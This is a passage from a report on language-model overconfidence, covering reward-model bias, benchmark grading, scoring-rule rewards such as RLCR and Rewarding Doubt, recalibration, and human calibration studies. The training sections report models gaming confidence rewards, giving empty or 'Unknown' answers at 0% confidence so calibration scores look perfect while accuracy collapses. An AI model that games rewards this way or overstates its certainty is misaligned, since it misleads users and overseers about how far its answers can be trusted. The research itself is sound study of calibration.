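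Leng and colleagues also compared two language models before and after preference training, asking each to rate its confidence on common-sense questions from 0 to 10. One was trained with PPO and the other with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. The models gave a broad range of scores before this training and mostly the top ones afterwards.

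A control experiment shows how strong the bias can become. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO and an ordinary reward model, but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. The resulting model got 90.4% of a set of science questions right and had an ECE of 0.096. That ECE equals its error rate, as it would if the model claimed 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.505, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.651 for a model trained without requests for confidence.

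### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to remove the bias. One of them, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Each answer appears once with a high confidence score and once with a low one. The model learns to give higher scores to high confidence on the better answer and to low confidence on the worse one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It strips the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and then adjusts that reward:

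$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here Δ is a running average of past rewards and s is the stated confidence, scaled from 0 to 1. An answer whose reward is one point above average gains a point if the model states 100% confidence and loses a point if it states 0%.

Both corrections lowered calibration error. On the science questions, Llama3-8B's ECE was 0.068 with ordinary PPO, 0.027 with PPO-M and 0.032 with PPO-C. On school mathematics problems, PPO-M cut the model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary PPO. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed about the same.

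However, PPO-C has the same flaw as the symmetric linear score. Its adjustment rises or falls linearly with s, so when an answer's expected reward is above average, the model does best by claiming 100%. Both corrections rely on the reward model or the dataset to determine which answers are good, so neither checks whether answers are right.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence gives almost no clue to which answers are wrong. After PPO-M, Mistral-7B had an ECE of only 0.011 on the science questions, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

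### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading creates a separate pressure towards confident answers. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting doubt.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. These benchmarks can matter even when training doesn't use them directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later *Nature* version of the argument, that developers choose data, methods and models by benchmark scores.

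Their comparison of two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA shows the effect. The last two columns apply different penalties to the same results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.206 | −0.562 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking.

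This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it does not fully explain why they claim 99% confidence. On most of these tests, a correct guess gets full credit even if the model adds "I'm only 30% sure", because accuracy grading ignores stated confidence. A biased reward model, by contrast, gives higher scores to answers that state high confidence.

### Grading with a stated threshold

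Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will penalize errors. The instructions state a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t.

Test designers have long penalized wrong answers, and BAS uses the same penalty formula to score stated confidence. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the prompt and apply it to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. Without a stated penalty, the prompt doesn't specify how cautious a model should be, and no single level of caution is best for every use.

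Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They scored the responses with an equivalent rule that gives partial credit for abstaining. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered would have.

A negative score at the 90% threshold means that more than 10% of the answers given were wrong. The rules made answering worthwhile only when a model was at least 90% sure, so such a score is evidence of overconfidence that does not depend on any stated percentage. The experiment tested no threshold above 90%.

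Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a 50% threshold, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The new grading would therefore reward a useful safeguard, but this result doesn't show that models developed under that grading would become better calibrated.

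### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Reinforcement learning can also distort token probabilities when it rewards a model only for being right. Suppose that, given the evidence available to the model, answer A is 60% likely to be right and answer B is 40% likely. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A model that always writes A will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, even though A is only 60% likely to be right.

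Supervised fine-tuning has no such incentive, because its log loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. *Know When You're Wrong* tested the difference by giving Qwen3-4B further training on identical data by three methods. One was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Confidence was the normalized token probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. The results are averages over seven tasks:

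| Version | Right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best. The paper's summary says that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the table gives little support for this. ECE fell under both methods, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had also already been trained with GRPO. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the repair may not carry over to other tasks.

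The starting model rarely expressed intermediate levels of confidence. In one test, it answered trivia questions and looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups from 25% to 31% of questions, so only about 6% of its confidence figures lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%, so users could adjust the model's caution far more than before.

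### A bias towards the model's own answers

The chat format adds another distortion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six models a question with a possible answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The researchers repeated this for all four options, so most of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and many were probably ones it would not have chosen.

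All six models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The average increase was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 points for stated percentages, and 27 points when models chose from a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the increase was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

The answer was identical in both cases, so the extra confidence cannot reflect better evidence. A user can reduce the bias without retraining by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. This improved average calibration for every method of asking, though the models remained overconfident. The bias is also a reason for caution when a developer asks a model to check its work in the same conversation that produced it.

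### Where the stated number comes from

A model may contain better information about its errors than it states. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers but got 57.2% right, and its stated confidence predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to make the same prediction. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.837.

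Cacioli describes three other 2026 studies that help explain this gap. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model computes its confidence while writing the answer, stores it near the answer and retrieves it when asked. Miao and Ungar found that the internal signals for calibration and stated confidence point in unrelated directions, so one can change without the other. Zhao and colleagues identified circuits that raise the stated confidence of wrong answers.

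Training data without examples of doubt can also teach a model to state high confidence almost every time. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma to state confidence based on how often ten sampled answers were right, but at first used only questions where Gemma's most common answer was right. Nearly all the target figures were therefore 95%, and the model could easily fit them by stating a high number every time. After training, it gave near-maximum confidence even more often (98.4% of the time), and its AUROC fell to 0.509.

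In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) used 450 short stories to study how Qwen3-4B expresses doubt. One was about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. The clues settled the answer in 150 stories but not in the other 300. In those 300, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 27% when it could say "I don't know". When it rated its certainty from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of cases. It may sometimes have chosen 5 because it was certain that the clues were insufficient.

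Mazzaccara and colleagues then broke the model's internal computation into features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can measure and change separately. Many features shared by both kinds of story supported answers stated with certainty, while a small, dedicated set produced words such as "might". Switching off the 20 main uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of doubt from 99% to 0%, but switching off the 20 main certainty features had no effect on answers stated with certainty. This model appears to state certainty by default and to express doubt only when a specific signal is strong enough to override that default.

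Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 answers that expressed too much confidence in words, and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know". It corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. For those scores, the model already gave "5" an average token probability of 95%, so the extra signal was too weak to change the number. This suggests that a fix for overconfident wording may correct very few overconfident scores. Both studies used models with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), so the mechanisms may differ in the much larger models that most people use.

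### Where the evidence is mixed

RLHF can improve some measures of calibration. In most of the tests that Leng and colleagues ran on Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered ECE. On common-sense questions, for example, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose slightly, from about 92.6% to 93.7%, and its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

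Studies also disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated in models trained with RLHF. In 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) in all six chat models they tested, with an average ECE of 0.61 against 0.29. Their tests asked about every answer option, and three out of four options were wrong. A model that gave 86% to every option would have an ECE of 0.61, so the result may largely reflect models agreeing with whatever answer they are shown. It does not show that stated percentages are equally poor for answers the model chooses itself.

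Some recent models understate their confidence, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when naming authors and Claude Opus 5.5 did in the satellite study. Model size may play a part. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a study by Wen and colleagues in which larger models showed the hard-easy effect, while smaller models were overconfident on both easy and hard tasks.

The effect of longer reasoning is also unclear. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reports that Lacombe and colleagues found it made models more overconfident, while Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than chat models did. These studies compared finished models or different amounts of reasoning. To find out which stage of training made the Claude models cautious, researchers would need to test versions saved at each stage.

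## Training models to state confidence they can justify

A developer can penalize false certainty by using a scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and states its confidence, then a program checks the answer and scores the confidence against the result. If the rule is proper, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right.

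### The log score as a reward

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score to train Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on trivia questions. The model wrote an answer, then rated its confidence with a whole number from 0 to 10. Only the rating earned a reward, so training could change the model's confidence but not its answers.

Before training, the model mostly gave ratings of 8 or above, although it got only 63% of the questions right. After training, it used much more of the scale. Its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. The two reward corrections Leng and colleagues proposed for RLHF had little effect on the same questions, with ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361.

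Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip confidence at 99.9% to avoid an infinite penalty, so all confidence levels above that earn the same reward. They consider the effect minor, which is true for trivia, but training with this reward could not teach a model to distinguish one error in 1,000 from one in a million.

The rating scale is even more limiting, because it has nothing between 90% and 100%. Choosing 10 instead of 9 raises the reward for a right answer by ln(0.999/0.9), or 0.10, and lowers the reward for a wrong one by ln(0.1/0.001), or 4.61. The higher rating pays only if the chance of being right is above

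$$\frac{4.61}{4.61+0.10}\approx 97.8\%$$

Even a perfectly trained model would give the same confidence score of 10 to an answer with a 98% chance of being right and to one with a 99.99% chance.

Marking errors can also affect what the model learns at this level. The program accepted a trivia answer if enough of its words matched a listed answer. If such a program rejected 3% of right answers, the model would earn the most reward by saying 9 even when its answer was certainly right, because the reward depends on whether the program accepts the answer.

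### Adding a reward for right answers

Damani and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy and calibration together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence:

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

As before, a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A calibrated model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of

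$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

Since p² rises with p, the model always does better by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score changes the expected reward to

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier penalty | Expected reward with log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
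| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.93 |

With the log penalty, a model that states its confidence honestly has a negative expected reward when its chance of being right is between 0 and about 65%. It can instead get a reward of exactly 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. On a question it would get right half the time, this gives a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

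The problem comes from the bottom of the scale. Raising the chance of being right from 0 to 1% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward for correctness, but an honest statement of 1% has an expected log loss of 0.056. A larger reward for right answers helps without fully solving the problem. If a right answer earns λ points, the expected reward still falls as p rises wherever p is below

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}$$

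That is 27% for λ = 1 and 0.7% for λ = 5. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite λ removes the problem entirely.

### How models exploit confidence rewards

Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to test whether a model would learn to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence instead of making a real prediction. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34% of draws correctly. With the log penalty, it almost always gave the invalid answer, and it ended up with 0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of zero.

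The same thing happened on real questions when training rewarded only calibration and could change the whole response. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, again with perfect calibration. Applying the reward only to the confidence and the reasoning behind it kept accuracy at 62%. Rewarding Doubt avoids the problem the same way, by leaving the answers out of training.

However, a model trained on real questions with a reward for right answers and a log penalty did not exploit this combination. Its accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

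Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found exploitation on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied documents. In one version of the document task they removed two documents at random, which made a question harder if the answer depended on them. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

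| Reward | Documents, easy | Documents, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty, scaled down | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 42.6% |

The log penalty destroyed the model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In the document task, it cut accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. An average calibration score would not reveal the loss of accuracy, because a wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score.

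Doubling the Brier penalty causes a similar problem. The expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p, the chance of a right answer, is below 50%. A bounded rule is therefore safe only if its penalty is small enough compared with the reward for right answers. On questions the model could usually answer, it exploited even the log penalty only slightly. Its accuracy on the easier problems in BigMath, another mathematics set, was 93.9%, compared with 95.4% when it was rewarded only for right answers.

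In the last row of the table, the penalty is about 0.19 times the log score, which is equivalent to setting λ to about 5.3. A deliberately wrong answer then earns a higher reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%, and the model showed no sign of exploiting this. Tan and colleagues suggest removing the remaining incentive to give wrong answers by clipping confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%, but that would also give every claim above 99.5% the same reward. Clipping only the bottom of the scale would remove the incentive and still let rewards vary above 99.5%.

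### Keeping the log penalty near 100%

The developer therefore has to choose between two flawed penalties. The Brier penalty is easier to train with, but it barely separates different degrees of near certainty. If a model is right 99% of the time and claims 99.99%, the overclaim lowers its expected reward by 0.0001 under the Brier score and by 0.036 under the log score, about 370 times as much. A difference of 0.0001 is easily lost in the noise of training, because getting a single answer right or wrong changes the reward by a point or more. The log penalty gives a usable signal, but it can reward deliberate failure.

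This conflict is not inevitable. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, the same formula as BAS, so it keeps the log score's severity only near 100%. The expected reward of a calibrated model is

$$p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Its slope is −ln(1 − p), which is positive for every p above zero, so better answers always pay.

In practice, the hybrid did less well on the hardest material. Its accuracy on the document task was within about three percentage points of that from training that rewarded only right answers, but on DeepMath it fell to 33.1% on easy problems and 29.2% on hard ones. Accuracy stayed above zero, so the model had not learned to fail deliberately, as it did under the plain log penalty. One possible cause is that the reward for trying hard problems is tiny. A 10% chance of success gives an expected reward of 0.1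 when only right answers count, 0.01 under RLCR and 0.005 under the hybrid. Another is that a single wrong answer at 99.99% confidence loses 8.2 points, which could outweigh what the model learns from many other answers. Neither explanation was tested directly, and a larger model might do better.

The confidence thresholds a reward emphasizes also affect whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues compared a series of rewards that shift weight from users with low confidence thresholds to users with high ones, ending with the hybrid. Models trained with rewards that emphasized low thresholds were generally more overconfident on average, and models trained only for right answers were the most overconfident. The main exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, which often gave its answers in an invalid format. A developer whose users need very reliable answers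 therefore has some reason to prefer a reward that emphasizes high thresholds, as long as it doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Why models keep stating the same few values

Even a well-designed reward may be slow to change how a model states confidence, because reinforcement learning only scores responses the model gives. Wang and colleagues found that, before this training, the confidence levels stated by the models they tested were concentrated on a few high values. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

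They explain the effect with a simplified model that chooses from a list of confidence values. If πᵢ is the probability of stating value i, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it and J is the average expected reward, then the training signal for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Rewards give a model almost no training signal towards a confidence level it almost never states, however good that level would be. Suppose the right confidence is 40%, but the model outputs 40% only once in every 1,000 answers and 95% the rest of the time. Under the Brier score, the signal towards 40% is about 0.0003. It would be about 250 times as strong if the model already output 40% half the time. Likewise, a model that never outputs 99.9% cannot learn from rewards when that figure is justified.

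Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR and two related methods. ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models' average confidence moved closer to their average accuracy, while their confidence in individual answers became a worse guide to which were right. After RLCR, accuracy was 39 points lower on the MinervaMath test than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

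Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The confidence target for each answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. Training uses equal numbers of answers for each target, so the model learns to use the whole scale. The model learns confidence from all of these answers, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

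CalibSFT roughly doubled the number of different confidence values the model gave for each question during later training, and it improved average calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study. However, its targets at the top of the scale are higher than the data support. The target is 100% when all 50 answers were right, but with 50 successes in 50 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 5.8%. The format also allows only two decimal places, so a model cannot state a confidence of 0.999.

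### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

After training, calibration error was higher on new kinds of questions than on the kind used in training. In this table, the "before" figure in the first row is from the original chat model, and those in the other rows are from a model trained only to give right answers.

| Method and training data | ECE on similar questions | ECE on new kinds of questions |
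|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, trivia | 0.346 → 0.023 | Medical exams: 0.448 → 0.115; common sense: 0.282 → 0.293 |
| RLCR, questions about documents | 0.37 → 0.03 | Six datasets: 0.46 → 0.21 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | Five datasets: 0.49 → 0.25 |
| RLCR, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 0.315 → 0.145 | Eight datasets: 0.515 → 0.312 |
| Rewarding Doubt, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 0.315 → 0.169 | Eight datasets: 0.515 → 0.240 |
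| CalibSFT then RLCR, mathematics | 0.315 → 0.086 | Eight datasets: 0.515 → 0.182 |
| CalibSFT then Rewarding Doubt, mathematics | 0.315 → 0.143 | Eight datasets: 0.515 → 0.189 |

The improvement on new tasks is real in all but one case, but even the best result on the eight datasets leaves an average gap of 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A user who moves one of these models to a new subject should not assume that answers it gives with 99% confidence are still right 99% of the time.

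These averages don't show how often the models are wrong when they state a confidence of 95% or more. The ECE figures for RLCR and CalibSFT use a single bin for everything from 90% up, and Rewarding Doubt allows only two values in that range. The models are also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters in most of the experiments.

Rewarding Doubt can also make a model underconfident on easy questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained only for right answers got 94.7% right and had an ECE of 0.030. After Rewarding Doubt, it got 95.0% right, but its ECE was 0.163. Overconfidence can add at most 0.05 to the ECE of a model that is wrong 5% of the time, so most of the error must have been underconfidence. This is a serious problem for someone who needs to know which answers are almost certainly right.

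Damani and colleagues also checked a model's confidence without an answer key, by asking it the same question several times and adding up its average confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. A model that gives 90% to "Paris" on one attempt and 90% to "Lyon" on another must be overconfident in at least one of them. After RLCR, the totals clustered around 100% on questions like those used in training. On new tasks they often exceeded 100%, but were closer to it than the totals from the model trained only to answer correctly.

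They also tested how much it helped to ask the model to write about its uncertainty before stating a number. Adding this step to the model trained only for right answers lowered its ECE on questions about documents from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 without the step and 0.03 with it, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Calibration without reinforcement learning

A developer can also apply a scoring rule in supervised fine-tuning. According to Tan and colleagues, ConfTuner, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, does this with a version of the Brier score for a fixed list of confidence values. Because it uses the Brier score, it too gives little weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99%.

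REHEARSE, the scored quiz that Fang and colleagues put in the prompt, involves no training. Its main version uses a log score, which is a proper scoring rule, unlike their linear rule. Across four models and three tests, the full method lowered average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. Much of that improvement came from an instruction to think step by step, which alone lowered ECE to 0.166 and raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77.8%. The quiz alone lowered ECE only to 0.279. For o3-mini, the strongest of the four models before calibration, the full method lowered ECE from 0.101 to 0.087.

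Fang and colleagues took the game's questions from a test of common misconceptions and measured the results on academic, trivia and school mathematics questions, so these gains did carry over to new tasks. But the game caps confidence at 99%, and its record covers only 50 questions. A calibrated model that stated 99% every time would make at least one error in only about four games out of ten. A model can learn from the record that it is badly overconfident, but not whether its 99% should be 99.9%.

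The third option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence figures afterwards. The developer collects answers already marked right or wrong and uses them to convert each stated figure into a more accurate one. Temperature scaling does this for token probabilities by dividing the output layer's raw scores by a constant. With two options and a constant of 2, 99.99% becomes about 99%. Isotonic regression, which works on any confidence figure, fits a curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. It can correct errors that differ across confidence levels, which a single constant would miss.

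Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used both methods on four older models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. They fitted the temperature on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and used another 1,000 from the same dataset for their main experiments. To check their results, they also applied isotonic regression to verbalized confidence, which the models gave by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale.

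Recalibration of this kind can greatly reduce average error when the new questions resemble the old ones, but it cannot recover distinctions that the model never made. "Almost certain" covers everything from 90% to 100%, so all answers with that label get the same figure after correction. Isotonic regression can also create false certainty. If all 200 practice answers in the top group are right, the method converts that group's confidence to 100%, although the 95% upper bound on the group's error rate is still 1.5%. Correcting a claim of 99.9% would take thousands of practice answers at that confidence level, and the correction could still be wrong for a new type of question.

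The correction also changes only the figure the user sees. Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B and found that it declined fewer questions when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. Recalibrating an agent's reported confidence from 99% to 90% therefore does not make the agent more cautious. To change what the agent does, a developer would also have to use the corrected figure in the rule that decides when it acts.

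## How often people are wrong when they are certain

The people who oversee language models also claim to be nearly certain, and psychologists were studying such claims long before chatbots existed.

### The 1977 experiments

In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked volunteers hundreds of general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. The volunteers rated the probability that each answer was right, from 50% to 100%. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that the answers they rated at 100% were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

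A percentage scale stops at 100%, so it cannot show how sure someone is beyond that point. In a second experiment, people instead gave the odds that their answers were right. They saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, and judged which cause in each pair was more common in the United States. Their odds roughly matched their accuracy up to about 3 to 1, but accuracy hardly rose between odds of 3 to 1 and 100 to 1.

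To check that people understood odds, the experimenters repeated the study after a twenty-minute lecture and a chart converting odds to probabilities. The middle row of this table comes from that repeat:

| Stated odds of being right | Errors implied | Right | Actual errors as a multiple of those implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1 in 101 | 73% | 27 |
| 1,000 to 1 (after the lecture) | 1 in 1,001 | about 83% | about 170 |
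| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 in 10,001 or fewer | 85–90% | at least 1,000 |

People were more accurate at the longest odds than at 100 to 1, so the odds carried some information. But people who said "a million to one" were right only often enough to justify odds between 6 to 1 and 9 to 1.

Most people meant the odds they gave. When the experimenters asked 42 people whether they would bet on the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better, 39 were willing, and together they would have lost more than $140. In a last version, the experimenters played the bets. Thirteen of 19 people accepted, and 12% of their answers at those odds were wrong, which makes the true odds about 7 to 1. Each of them would have lost between $1 and $11 if the experimenters had collected.

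Higher stakes don't seem to reduce overconfidence. Plous cites a 1974 study by Joan Sieber in which overconfidence grew when people had more incentive to do well. Plous also cites a 1987 review that documented 350 innocent people convicted of capital or potentially capital crimes in the United States, although their guilt was supposed to have been proven beyond reasonable doubt. The review doesn't count correct convictions, so it gives no error rate.

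More information can make overconfidence worse. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study in four parts and asked the same questions after each part. After the first, they got 26% right and were 33% confident on average. Their confidence rose with each part but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. Someone who reviews a model's safety by reading hundreds of pages about it could easily become more confident without becoming more accurate.

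### Did the questions exaggerate the problem?

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that overconfidence in quiz studies was largely due to the choice of questions. When people don't know an answer, they rely on cues. A German who doesn't know which of two cities is larger might pick the one with a football team in the top league. Among pairs of large West German cities where only one had such a team, that choice was right 91% of the time. Someone who uses this cue and feels 91% sure is well calibrated if the pairs are drawn at random, but will look overconfident if a quiz writer picks pairs for which the cue fails. Quiz writers do this because they like questions that catch people out, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong.

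To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students 50 general knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The cities were a random sample of those in West Germany with more than 100,000 people.

| | General knowledge | Randomly sampled cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Right overall | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Right when "100%" confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |

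The average overconfidence disappeared when the researchers sampled questions at random. It came back when they picked 50 city questions as hard as the general knowledge ones, so the subject of the questions was not the cause.

The errors at 100% fell by two thirds, but students were still wrong about one time in eleven, even though the instructions told them to choose 100% only if they were absolutely certain. They were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, a pattern called overextremity, but they were not overconfident overall. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people who say 100% think they remember the answer directly instead of inferring it from a cue, and that their memory is sometimes wrong.

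The students judged their accuracy better when asked, at the end, to estimate what share of their answers at each confidence level had been right. Even for answers they had given at 100% confidence, they estimated that only 93% were right, and the true figure over both sets of questions was 88.8%. For answers given at 91% to 99%, they estimated 82.7% and the true figure was 81.6%. Warning them about overconfidence made no detectable difference, and offering a prize for the best performance raised their confidence without raising their accuracy.

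An organization could likewise ask its safety reviewers how often they think they were wrong when they called a risk "very low". Their answers may be more accurate than the original ratings, although the students had just answered 350 questions and a reviewer may have made only a few such judgements.

### Experts who are well calibrated, and some who are underconfident

Some professionals do much better than the volunteers of 1977. Plous compares American weather forecasters, whose predicted chances of rain matched how often it rained almost perfectly, with physicians, who greatly overestimated the chance that patients had pneumonia. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. The well-calibrated groups all get regular feedback on their judgements.

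Even a good record in forecasting rain is weak evidence about claims of 99.9% certainty. By the rule of three, a forecaster who made one such claim every day would need more than eight years without a mistake to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

Experts on foreign policy have had mixed results. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study, which found such experts generally overconfident. But when David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in 2014, they found that the forecasts were well calibrated and erred mainly toward underconfidence. The analysts were more underconfident about harder forecasts and those that mattered more for policy, the opposite of what the hard-easy effect predicts.

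Incentives may explain some of the difference. Issues in Science and Technology points out that experts may fear decision-makers will reward bravado or vagueness more than candour. Analysts have a reason to hedge if they expect to be blamed for confident mistakes. Experts who get invited back for bold predictions have a reason to avoid hedging. A company's safety reviewer could feel either pressure, depending on whether the company worries more about delaying a release or about being proved wrong later.

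### Pushing group forecasts towards the extremes

Averaging several people's forecasts often produces a number that is too close to 50%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that random errors near the ends of the scale can go much further toward the middle than away from it. If the right figure is 98%, a forecaster can be too high by at most two points but too low by far more, so errors lower the average. The second is that each forecaster has only part of the group's information and stays closer to 50% to allow for what they don't know.

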